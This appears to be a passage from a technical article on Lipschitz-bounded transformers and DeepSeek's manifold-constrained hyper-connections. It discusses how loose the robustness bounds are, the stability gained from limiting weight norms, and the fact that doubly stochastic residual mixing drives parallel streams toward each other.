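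The last model matched the baseline but needed four times as much training text, and its bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to be a useful guarantee. The model with a bound of 10 gives the correct token a typical probability of 0.6%, compared with 3.8% for the baseline. Even a bound of 10 offers little protection against edited text. The embeddings have a root mean square of at most 1, so replacing a token can move its embedding by up to 2, and the output scores could change by up to 20.

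The bounds are probably very loose, as products of layer norms usually are. In the model with the $10^{264}$ bound, the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, so typical inputs stay far below the worst case. However, small activations do not show that the model resists an attack. The perceptron pair is the only direct test of robustness among these experiments.

The evidence for stability is stronger. The modified transformer diverged without weight limits but trained successfully with them, even without any of the usual stabilising measures, such as layer normalisation. The benefit persisted at a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$, so a small global Lipschitz constant cannot explain it. Controlling the size of each weight matrix is a more likely explanation, as in Lin and colleagues' account of spectral normalisation in GANs. The limits did not have to be exact, since the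 spectrally normalised weights exceeded them by around 10%. The small activations might also permit low-precision training and inference, though Newhouse and colleagues leave that to future work.

DeepSeek's manifold-constrained hyper-connections apply a norm limit to the residual connections of a language model. Hyper-connections replace the single residual path with several parallel streams, which a learned matrix mixes at each layer. Repeated mixing can make signals grow or vanish. DeepSeek's version keeps the matrix entries non-negative and alternately rescales the rows and columns so that each sums to 1. These row and column sums limit the spectral norm to 1. Products of such matrices have the same property, so mixing cannot amplify a signal at any depth.

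Mixing under this limit can still make the streams nearly identical. A mixing matrix with rows $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$ preserves the average of two streams but shrinks their difference to 0.4 times its original size, and ten such steps leave about a ten-thousandth of it. The limit also leaves the attention and feed-forward layers unconstrained, so it supports stable training but does not bound how much the model's output changes when its input is altered.
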